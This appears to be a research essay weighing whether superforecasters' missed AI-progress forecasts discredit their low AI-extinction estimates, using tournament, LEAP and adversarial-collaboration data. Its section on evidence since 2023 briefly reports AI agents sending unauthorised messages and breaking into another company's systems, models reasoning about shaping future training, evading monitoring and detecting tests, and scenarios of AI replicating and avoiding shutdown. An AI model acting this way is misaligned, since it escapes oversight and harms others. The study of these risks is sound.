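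That is a small increase, but the surprise that prompted it was also small. A forecaster should expect a result at or above the 75th percentile a quarter of the time, whereas the superforecasters in 2022 gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance. It is also unclear whether language models are good at conditional forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasting among the open problems. And because the models search the web, they may find the LEAP forecasts and partly copy them, so they aren't a fully separate source of evidence.

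### Whether superforecasters revised as their answers implied

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI's speed, so we can compare the conditional forecasts with how people respond when they actually learn something. In 2022, the superforecasters' median date for an advanced AI system that could, among other things, pass a demanding Turing test was 2060, while the AI experts' was 2046. In LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, superforecasters had shorter timelines than the experts. The medians are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

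| LEAP forecast, spring 2026 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI before 2100 | 80% | 80% |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| Year AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |

AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Strictly, panelists forecast whether most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

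Superforecasters also changed their views more than experts did in the short time the panel has run. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

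The superforecasters may still be underestimating the speed of AI progress. At the start of the eighth wave, the best AI system could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate. The superforecasters expected that length to reach 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluator METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

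These timelines imply an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and half that, 40%, by 2047, so the chance by 2070 must lie between 40% and 80%. In the 2022 follow-up survey, the chance of AGI by 2070 was 13%. Putting 40% and 80% into the formula above raises the superforecasters' extinction estimate from 0.225% to between 0.47% and 0.82%, roughly two to four times as high. If their AI catastrophe estimate rose in the same proportion, the tournament's 2.13% for 2100 would become 4% to 8%.

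The predicted rise in the risk estimate depends on which 2022 forecast is the starting point. When asked when Nick Bostrom would say that AGI exists, the superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, much more than the 13% by 2070 in the follow-up survey. Fewer than 35 people answered that question, and it relies on the judgement of Bostrom alone, who might accept a weaker system as AGI. But if those figures are used, the superforecasters' timelines have shortened much less since 2022, so their risk estimate should have risen less too.

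A direct check would compare the 2.13% with an unconditional AI catastrophe forecast from superforecasters in 2026, but the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave reports only the experts' medians for that question. It does show that superforecasters take lesser harms seriously. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with the experts' 62%. However, forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and its threshold of 50 deaths is far below the 800 million deaths in a catastrophe.

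Any comparison with 2.13% would also have to allow for differences in the forecasters and the question. LEAP has its own superforecasters, whose views may differ from those of the 88 in the tournament. Its catastrophe question concerns deaths directly caused by AI among people alive at the start of a five-year period, and forecasters might exclude some indirect harms that tournament participants had counted. These differences could hide a modest revision or make one appear where there was none. A 2026 median of around 6% would still suggest that the superforecasters' low estimate rested partly on expecting slow AI progress. If the median had stayed near 2% while they came to expect AGI sooner than the experts did, their mistake about AI's speed would have had little to do with their low estimate.

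## Whether misjudging AI's speed says anything about alignment difficulty

An AI extinction estimate depends on when advanced AI arrives, but also on alignment difficulty, meaning how hard it is to make such systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and on what happens afterwards. Writing the estimate as a product keeps these apart:

P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(dangerous goals) × P(failure to stop it) × P(everyone dies)

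Arrival means that people build AI capable of killing everyone early enough for it to do so by 2100. Each later factor is conditional on the earlier events having happened. P(dangerous goals) is therefore the chance that such an AI, once built, acquires goals that would lead it to do enormous harm. P(everyone dies) is the chance that nobody survives once people have failed to stop it.

The four AI questions that had resolved by mid-2025 test only part of the arrival factor. They don't cover robotics, the ability to run a project for months, or how quickly companies adopt new systems, all of which could affect when AI becomes dangerous. A system that writes perfect Olympiad proofs may be safe or unsafe, so the results provide no direct evidence about the other three factors.

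### Correcting one factor in the superforecasters' own estimates

Superforecasters have given separate estimates for factors much like these. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that divides the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six premises. Good Judgment, a company that runs forecasting projects with superforecasters, asked them for a probability on each premise. They first worked alone, then challenged each other's answers on a shared platform, and made their last updates in May 2023. The medians below come from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

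| Premise, assuming those above it | Superforecasters | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its situation | 80% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 90% | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 58% | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 65% |
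| This grows until AI permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 5% | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 40% | 95% |
| Product | 0.2% | 5% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about alignment difficulty and thought dangerous AI was more likely to be possible by 2070. The product of their probabilities is still about 25 times smaller than Carlsmith's, mainly because they expected unsafe AI to do limited damage and thought it would very rarely go on to overpower humanity.

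Suppose the superforecasters were still too cautious about timelines, and correct their 80% to 100% while leaving everything else alone:

1.00 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.26%

Before the correction, the product was 0.21%. The correction raises it by a quarter, and no further evidence about timelines could raise it more. On a separate question, the same forecasters gave only a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and raising that to 100% would multiply the risk by 2.5. But replacing their 5% for disempowerment with Carlsmith's 40% would multiply the risk by eight, and there is no way to tell from a mathematics score which of those two numbers is closer to the truth.

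The product rests on shaky estimates for the individual premises. When Good Judgment asked the superforecasters directly for the overall probability, they gave 1%, five times the product of their own medians. People may forget to assume the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones, or they may avoid giving any single premise a very high probability. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the list of premises treats catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining, when one could instead ask what it takes to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching safety took three successes, each 90% likely given the ones before, the risk would be 27%. The product shows where speed enters the estimate, but a small product is weak evidence that the risk is small.

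Carlsmith also considers the last premise largely ethical, since it concerns how bad permanent disempowerment would be. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the other premises gives 0.5%.

### Eight weeks of argument

A participant in the 2022 tournament, commenting on Carlsmith's post, wrote that their subgroup had hardly argued at all. Superforecasters might then have given low estimates because they had never properly heard the case for worry. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with a follow-up adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds.

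The 11 sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Neither group was chosen to be representative.

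The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a set of essays on AI risk beforehand, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a UK research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both tried to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as that group did.

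Participants forecast existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, which is slightly broader than extinction because it also includes a collapse that leaves the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to growing attention from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

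Several of the study's other questions help show which factor in the product the two groups disagree about. Both groups expected "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains, by 2100. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. Raising the sceptics' 90% to 100%, with everything else fixed, would move their final estimate from 0.12% to 0.13%.

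The difficulty of killing everyone explains some of the gap. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years, the sceptics gave a median of 1% and the concerned group gave 32%. That is still a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

The groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 12%, and the sceptics put it at 0.02%. They were closer on the chance that people would deliberately use AI to cause extinction, which the concerned group put at 0.5% and the sceptics at 0.03%. The product above leaves out such misuse, although the median sceptic thought it slightly more likely than AI intentionally causing extinction.

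### Events that would change their minds

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising, nearly all to be settled by 2030. For each, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The researchers used these to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't. A selection of the medians shows that some striking advances would change their risk estimates little.

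| Event by 2030 | Chance: sceptics | Chance: concerned | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Concerned group's risk if yes / no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | 20% | 10% | 0.12% / 0.10% | 20% / 24% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of code without bugs | 70% | 65% | 0.12% / 0.12% | 25% / 16% |
| AI forecasts better than the median of ten superforecasters | 19% | 33% | 0.20% / 0.10% | 26% / 21% |
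| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% | 1% / 0.10% | 25% / 23% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% | 2% / 24% |

The sceptics expected slightly faster progress on mathematics and coding than the concerned group did, yet they saw a far smaller risk. The mathematics question covered the Collatz conjecture and the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list and the Millennium Prize list. In November 2026 Anthropic's AI model Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified the proof. A reader who discounts people for underestimating AI should discount the concerned group more on this question. By the participants' own account, the result should hardly change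 what either group thinks about catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answers on mathematics and coding would, on average, leave a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant slightly further apart.

Tournament participants had shown a similar pattern a year earlier. Superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in 2025. The five-year difference between the two groups' forecasts looks small beside the difference between their extinction estimates.

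The evaluator question did the most to bring the two sides together. The question was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. For a typical pair of participants, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of the convergence would come from the concerned group worrying less if evaluators found nothing by 2030. The sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators did find these abilities, but they thought this so unlikely that it adds little to the expected convergence.

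These forecasts should be treated with caution because participants spent about ten minutes on most of them, and longer thought could change the answers a lot. The median sceptic gave a 15% chance that the United States would adopt at least four of 12 proposed AI policies by 2030. On a later version, which allowed about an hour, the median was 50% for at least five of the same 12.

### Measuring how much an answer would matter

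The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which is the amount by which a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. Let p be the forecaster's current estimate of catastrophe, c the chance that the event happens, p₁ the estimate if it does and p₀ the estimate if it doesn't. Then:

VOI = c × D(p₁, p) + (1 − c) × D(p₀, p)

D(x, p) = x × log(x / p) + (1 − x) × log((1 − x) / (1 − p))

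D measures how much accuracy the forecaster would expect to lose by keeping the old estimate p when the new evidence supports x. It is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the estimate moves away from p. Dividing the result by the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe gives a percentage of the maximum.

Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the event happens and lower it to 0.41% if it doesn't. A question about that event is worth about 9.5% of the maximum, the same as the median sceptic's single best question. A question about an event that would multiply the estimate by ten may score much lower if the forecaster considers the event nearly impossible.

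*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses value of information to test a method for finding better questions about AI risk. In interviews, the researchers asked three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk which plausible events would most change their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events with the probability of extinction along each branch. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely each event was and how it would affect their view of the risk.

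The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. The highest score, 6.3% of the maximum, went to a question about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 and people responding ineffectively. The second highest, 3.6%, went to a question about AI systems taking away basic freedoms by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Popular questions about capabilities scored far lower. One on AI matching human intelligence scored 0.14%, and one on a well-known bet about the Turing test scored 0.27%.

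This agrees with the adversarial collaboration, in which superforecasters said that evidence of AI doing real harm would change their estimates but capability milestones mostly wouldn't. Experts put more value than superforecasters on questions about whether developers had managed to align AI, though McCaslin and colleagues call the evidence for this difference weak because so few people took part.

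Value of information also depends on what the forecaster considers relevant. If superforecasters reason badly about AI, their judgement that capability milestones are unimportant may be one of their mistakes. These studies show that the superforecasters' low estimates don't rest mainly on expecting weak AI, but they can't show that the estimates are right.

### Why speed may matter after all

The two groups gave similar forecasts for powerful AI (90% and 88%) but disagreed widely about what would come next. Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

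The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long gap. AI might do 95% of cognitive tasks and still need people for uncommon but important ones, much as self-driving cars have struggled with unusual situations. Robots might lag far behind software, useful training data might run short, and people might choose not to deploy powerful systems widely. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but remain little used, while the concerned group gave 4%.

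So the two groups did disagree about speed. They agreed on when AI would outperform people at most cognitive work, but their forecasts of when it would dominate people differed by four centuries. If "arrival" in the calculation above means the arrival of AI that could kill everyone, the sceptics' 90% is too high, which leaves more room for a correction than the calculation suggests. The main sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues list include how long AI will take to far exceed humans in all relevant domains, how often it develops dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society responds.

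The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years support the same conclusion. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including human extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of these within a thousand years, but only 7.6% before 2100. The concerned group gave 40% and 35%. The sceptics therefore placed most of the danger in later centuries. If they came to expect AI to overtake humans by 2060, say, they ought to move some of that danger into this century. Nobody has asked them how much they would move, and many of the outcomes are much less severe than extinction.

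Speed can also affect the other factors in the product. Sceptics argued that people would notice dangerous behaviour early enough to respond, and that researchers would probably learn to align AI. Both arguments are weaker if people have ten years to do so rather than 50. Suppose, in the superforecasters' version of Carlsmith's calculation, that faster progress makes dangerous AI certain by 2070. Suppose also that having less time to prepare doubles the chance of a trillion-dollar failure to 50% and the chance of disempowerment to 10%. The product then rises from 0.2% to about 1%. Most of that increase comes from the two doublings, which are illustrative assumptions, and the missed AI forecasts can't be used to estimate how large these effects would be.

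Faster progress could reduce some risks. The three concerned participants who lowered their estimates after GPT-4 did so because a sudden advance had made governments and the public pay attention. Of the 22 participants, ten thought economic growth above 15% in a year before 2070 would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Those who expected lower risk reasoned that such growth would show people had managed to control very capable AI. The concerned group split six to five in favour of lower risk on this question, which was the most informative one in the study for them.

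*Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper about AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, traces disagreements over existential risk to different assumptions about how much of a complex system's behaviour people can design and how much emerges unplanned. A forecaster could revise all their timelines for AI progress without changing these assumptions.

### Evidence on dangerous goals and control since 2023

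Tests of whether AI systems misbehave without being told to give more direct evidence about the untested factors than mathematics scores do. By 2026 there was a good deal of such evidence. METR investigated an incident in which supposedly isolated AI agents had sent each other unauthorised messages and broken into another company's systems. Safety researchers also found models reasoning, unprompted, about how their behaviour in training would shape future models.

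These findings fit the concerned group's expectations better than the sceptics'. The median sceptic gave a 14% chance that by 2030 there would be at least four peer-reviewed demonstrations of AI models pursuing instrumental subgoals, which help with almost any final goal, such as gaining resources or preserving themselves. The concerned group gave 65%. For a large model showing that it could deceive human experts over a sustained period, the sceptics gave 5% and the concerned group 15%. The recent findings don't strictly settle either question, but they make the sceptics' estimates look too low.

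The break-in doesn't settle the evaluator question either, which requires an evaluator to conclude that models can replicate, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the answer depends heavily on what counts as having these abilities. A system that starts new copies of itself when someone turns one off is far easier to build than one that can infiltrate secure private computing clusters and run there in a decentralised way. A lenient evaluator might therefore answer yes years before a strict one.

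Even a clear yes would leave the groups far apart, because the median sceptic's estimate would rise only to 1%. Most sceptics accepted that AI could develop dangerous goals but doubted that this was likely. They thought that even if it did, people would probably stop it or some people would survive. No test has yet measured how well people would contain a system much more capable than themselves.

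Some recent evidence favours the sceptics. Developers have reported that newer models break out of test environments less often than earlier ones, which suggests that training against such behaviour can work. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models are becoming harder to monitor and often consider that they may be in a test. That makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

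How society will respond is even harder to infer from the forecasts. The sceptics relied on people reacting well to danger, yet they gave only a 10% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before deployment, while the concerned group gave 80%. If no such rule exists by then, the sceptics will have made the better forecast about regulation, but one of the safeguards that might have justified their low estimate of the risk will be missing.

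## Whether one habit of mind explains both the slow forecasts and the low risk

A forecaster can be wrong about AI's mathematics scores and still be right about extinction, because the two questions have little in common. An error about mathematics is evidence of an error about extinction only if something connects them, such as a single trait or assumption that lowers both the forecaster's predictions of AI capability and their estimates of risk.

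One habit of mind may have caused both superforecasters' slow AI forecasts and their low extinction estimate. If so, finding out that the AI forecasts were wrong makes it more likely that superforecasters have the habit and that it misleads them, which makes the extinction estimate less credible too. But the two could have separate causes. For example, superforecasters might have forecast slow progress because they didn't know about the latest models, and given a low extinction estimate because they believe people are very hard to wipe out. In that case, discovering their ignorance of the models gives no reason to doubt that belief. Forecasting slow progress also lowers the risk estimate directly, since later AI has less time to do harm before 2100, but an input correction already accounts for that.

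Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that superforecasters habitually expect too little change. If they do, the reader gives a 90% chance that they underestimate AI progress and a 50% chance that their extinction estimate is much too low. If they don't, these chances are 45% and 20%. The reader therefore starts with a 35% chance that the extinction estimate is much too low. Learning that superforecasters underestimated AI progress raises the probability of the habit to 67% and the probability that the extinction estimate is much too low to 40%. The second increase is small because forecasters without the habit would often have underestimated AI progress too, as the experts did. If forecasters without the habit had only a 10% chance of underestimating AI progress, the 35% would rise to 47%. If the slow AI forecasts and the low extinction estimate had separate causes, it would stay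 at 35%.

### Disagreements that went beyond AI

In the eight-week adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that many of the arguments between the sceptics (mostly superforecasters) and the concerned researchers were not really about AI. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought the claim that AI would end humanity needed very strong support, because humanity has existed for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought the same of the claim that people could keep living alongside something smarter than themselves.

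The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. They also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did, who thought such arguments a poor guide to the future. A concerned participant called the two approaches "default-success" and "default-failure". Sceptics listed what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants listed what would have to go right for it to survive.

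Each side also trusted its own kind of people. For the sceptics, the question with the highest median value of information was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI by 2030. The concerned group's second most informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates, but the median sceptic would not have changed their estimate at all in response. If the two sides had disagreed only on facts about AI, each should have had more to learn from the other's changes of mind.

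These are the researchers' observations of 22 people, and nobody measured how strongly each person held these beliefs. The researchers also picked the sceptics for their low estimates, so the sceptics' reasoning may not be typical of superforecasters. But teams in the 2022 tournament made many of the same arguments in their written rationales.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a difference in worldview. If the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, it may be making an exception for an idea it is attached to. The institute would like to know whether the same difference appears in other debates.

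### Five candidate habits

The tournament and the collaboration suggest five possible common causes. Each would also affect other forecasts, so we can test them.

| Habit | Effect on AI capability forecasts | Effect on AI extinction estimate | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming that the world changes slowly | Too slow | Low for this century, higher for later ones | Slow forecasts for other technologies |
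| Relying on base rates | Depends on which past record one uses | Low | Good forecasts where there is a long record |
| Distrusting arguments with many steps | Little effect on test scores | Low | Low estimates for other unprecedented disasters |
| Knowing little about AI | Too slow, if the forecaster misses recent advances | Could be too low or too high | Estimates that change with study |
| General optimism about disasters | No clear effect | Low | Low estimates for asteroids and nuclear war |

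Sceptics in the collaboration argued that new technology takes a long time to develop and spread, and that old technology lasts longer than people expect. One said their view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Assuming that change is slow could produce both the slow forecasts and the low risk estimates, and it would also explain why the sceptics expected most of the danger from AI to come after 2100. But evidence can evidently shift superforecasters' assumption, since by 2026 a newer panel of them expected AGI slightly sooner than experts did.

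A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. Some tournament teams pointed out that AI had missed predicted milestones, and one team said that, given the base rate, AI was very unlikely to kill even 10% of people. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, a participant who was unprepared to meet "smart people who thought recent AI advances were mostly hype". A long record of AI hype could make a forecaster doubt both that AI will improve quickly and that it will ever be dangerous.

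Forecasters who rely on base rates can reach different conclusions depending on which past cases they count. A forecaster who looked at the recent jump in MATH scores would have expected rapid improvement. On extinction, the concerned group had its own base rate, drawn from animals that died out after humans arrived, and one member lowered their estimate after learning more about how often that had happened. Relying on base rates therefore explains the superforecasters' low forecasts of both AI progress and extinction risk only together with their choice of past cases.

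Three of the 11 sceptics said their biggest disagreement with the concerned group was over the long chain of events that extinction would require. One compared the concerned group's scenarios to the fears that Y2K, a computer date bug, would cause chaos in 2000. Distrust of such long arguments would lower an extinction estimate, but it has little to do with how well an AI system will answer exam questions in two years. If it is the main reason for the low risk estimate, the missed benchmark forecasts are hardly evidence against that estimate.

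Another reader of the institute's summary suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because it has to explain why AI might wipe out humanity when no earlier technology has. Sceptics can simply point to that record. A third reader agreed but didn't think this helped the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them. That is a fair reason for caution, but it doesn't show how low the estimate should be.

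Superforecasters had less technical knowledge than AI experts, and some admitted it. A sceptic who had to forecast the price of computing power wrote that they were "operating completely outside of my area of expertise". Superforecasters' limited knowledge could explain why they failed to take account of the latest models in 2022.

It is less clear that ignorance explains the low risk estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed AI experts and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same subgoals. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about such ideas, so the worry may have come first. The survey also shows that people can know a lot about AI but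 little about the case for worrying about it. Ignorance of recent models and ignorance of safety arguments are therefore separate causes, even if many superforecasters had both.

Learning the safety arguments during the collaboration barely changed the sceptics' estimates. When asked for the best arguments for concern, several sceptics named the speed of recent progress, so they knew about it and still saw little risk. But they may have missed an argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. A reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the group's case left this out.

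Some people may be optimistic in general, which would lower their estimates for every kind of disaster. But general optimism gives them no reason to expect slow progress in AI, and an optimist about technology might expect it to be fast. The superforecasters also weren't especially optimistic in absolute terms. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 9%, compared with 20% for the experts.

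### Hydrogen, carbon capture and nuclear war

People who assume that technology always moves slowly should underestimate progress in other fields too. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology. The figures below are from the institute's summary of the results, mentioned earlier.

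| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The superforecasters expected hydrogen to cost 40% less than it did and carbon capture to reach 32 times its actual level. The experts were further off on both, forecasting a hydrogen price 53% too low and carbon capture at 60 times its actual level. These errors are strong evidence against the idea that superforecasters think all technology moves slowly.

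The forecasts are compatible with a weaker version of the single-habit explanation, in which superforecasters expect less change than specialists do. Superforecasters predicted less change than the experts on all four AI questions and both climate questions. That made them less accurate than the experts on AI and more accurate on climate technology. The climate and AI experts were mostly different people, so the difference may arise because specialists expect too much of their own field, with AI as the exception.

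This weaker habit also fits the estimates for other dangers fairly well. Superforecasters and experts agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, where nothing new has to happen. General optimism would have lowered the superforecasters' estimate there too. The superforecasters' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.074% and the specialists' was 0.55%, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The specialists' figure is about seven times as high, almost the same ratio as for AI, although the gap is much smaller in percentage points.

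Forecasts of AI test scores cannot explain a sevenfold gap on nuclear war. The superforecasters seem to give low estimates for any man-made extinction, and would probably do so for AI even if they had predicted its progress perfectly. A general reluctance to expect dramatic breaks with the past could produce both these low estimates and the slow AI forecasts. The low estimates could also come from a separate belief that almost any disaster would leave survivors. Tournament teams made that argument about AI, pointing to people in the Sahara and to isolated tribes that an AI would have little reason to hunt down.

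### Differences between individuals

If one habit of mind produces both the slow forecasts and the low risk estimates, the two should be linked among individuals as well as between groups. Participants who expected slow AI progress should have given lower risk estimates than those who expected fast progress.

Part of this prediction holds. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A general trait may explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The dangers are linked, because advanced AI could make it easier to build a biological weapon or start a war. People also use small numbers differently, and someone who writes 1% to mean "hardly ever" will give higher estimates on every topic than someone who writes 0.01% to mean the same thing. Even if a trait does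 raise or lower all of a person's risk estimates, it need not affect how fast they expect AI to improve.

The evidence for a link is weaker on speed. The full tournament report, as quoted by a commenter, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI. Karger and colleagues likewise found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed, and did so more freely when events were unlikely to prove them wrong soon. That would make long-range estimates diverge without affecting forecasts for the next two years.

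Agreement about the near future is not conclusive, however, because small differences compound. Suppose one person expects some measure of AI's abilities to grow by 10% a year and another expects 20%. After two years, the second person's forecast is only 19% higher than the first's, which is easy to miss among other differences of opinion. By 2100, 78 years after the tournament, it is nearly 900 times as high. A habit of expecting slow change could therefore greatly affect the long-range estimates while barely changing the short-range ones.

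The AI experts give another reason to doubt a tight link between slow forecasts and low risk estimates. They also underestimated AI progress, but their risk estimates were much higher than the superforecasters'. If underestimating progress always meant that an extinction estimate was too low, the experts' 3% would be too low as well.

### Whether the experts are too pessimistic

A bias among the experts could also explain the gap between the groups. Clancy (2024) makes this case in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, where he weighs the benefits of faster science against the added danger of engineered pandemics. The result depends heavily on whose forecasts are used, because Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do.

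Clancy compares forecasts of whether natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and huge volcanic eruptions, will kill more than 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The third of participants most concerned about AI put the chance at 0.14%, while the least concerned third put it at 0.01%. Concern about AI is no reason to expect more natural disasters, so either the first group is too pessimistic about disasters in general or the second is too optimistic. Clancy thinks pessimism is more likely. People who worry too much about catastrophes may be drawn to study them for a living, but there is no obvious reason why people who worry too little would enter forecasting tournaments and do well. Superforecasters also learn when they were too optimistic, because their questions resolve, while experts may never get such feedback.

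This is a good argument that some participants have a general bias, but it doesn't show that the bias explains the gap between experts and superforecasters. Clancy's comparison groups participants by how much they worry about AI, whereas experts and superforecasters gave the same median estimate for natural extinction. The comparison also can't show which side is wrong. Over 78 years, a 0.14% chance corresponds to one such disaster about every 56,000 years, and a 0.01% chance to one about every 780,000 years. Geologists and astronomers could help decide between those rates.

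Tournaments may also select for complacency more than Clancy allows. Suppose a tournament asks about 20 unrelated events, each with a 1% chance of happening. There is an 82% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%. The advantage is only 0.0001 Brier points per question, so it would hardly ever decide who becomes a superforecaster. But someone who generally expects little to happen would gain more, on many more questions, as long as the world stayed fairly calm. This person's feedback would come from questions about things like elections and prices, so it wouldn't correct an underestimate of extinction risk.

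Clancy gives two more reasons to prefer the superforecasters. One comes from reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. For experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the people who best understood both sides' arguments saw less risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, and Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were. The median estimates were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. Someone who assumed that others shared their view would therefore have predicted badly if their own estimate was 32% and fairly well if it was 1.1%, whether or not they understood the arguments.

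The other reason is the experts' record. In a project that Gary Ackerman described in 2014, biosecurity experts and futurists estimated the chances that various groups would attack with biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their estimates add up to 1.23 expected attacks, the midpoints to 2.75 and the high ends to 5.4. There was apparently one attack. Clancy notes that this is closest to the low estimates but admits that it is weak evidence. If attacks occur independently and 2.75 are expected, there would still be one or none about a quarter of the time.

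Clancy estimates about a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right rather than the experts. That estimate was about biological risks and dates from May 2024, before the tournament's AI results were in. A reader could accept it for pandemics and still give the superforecasters less weight on AI, where their record is worse than the experts'.

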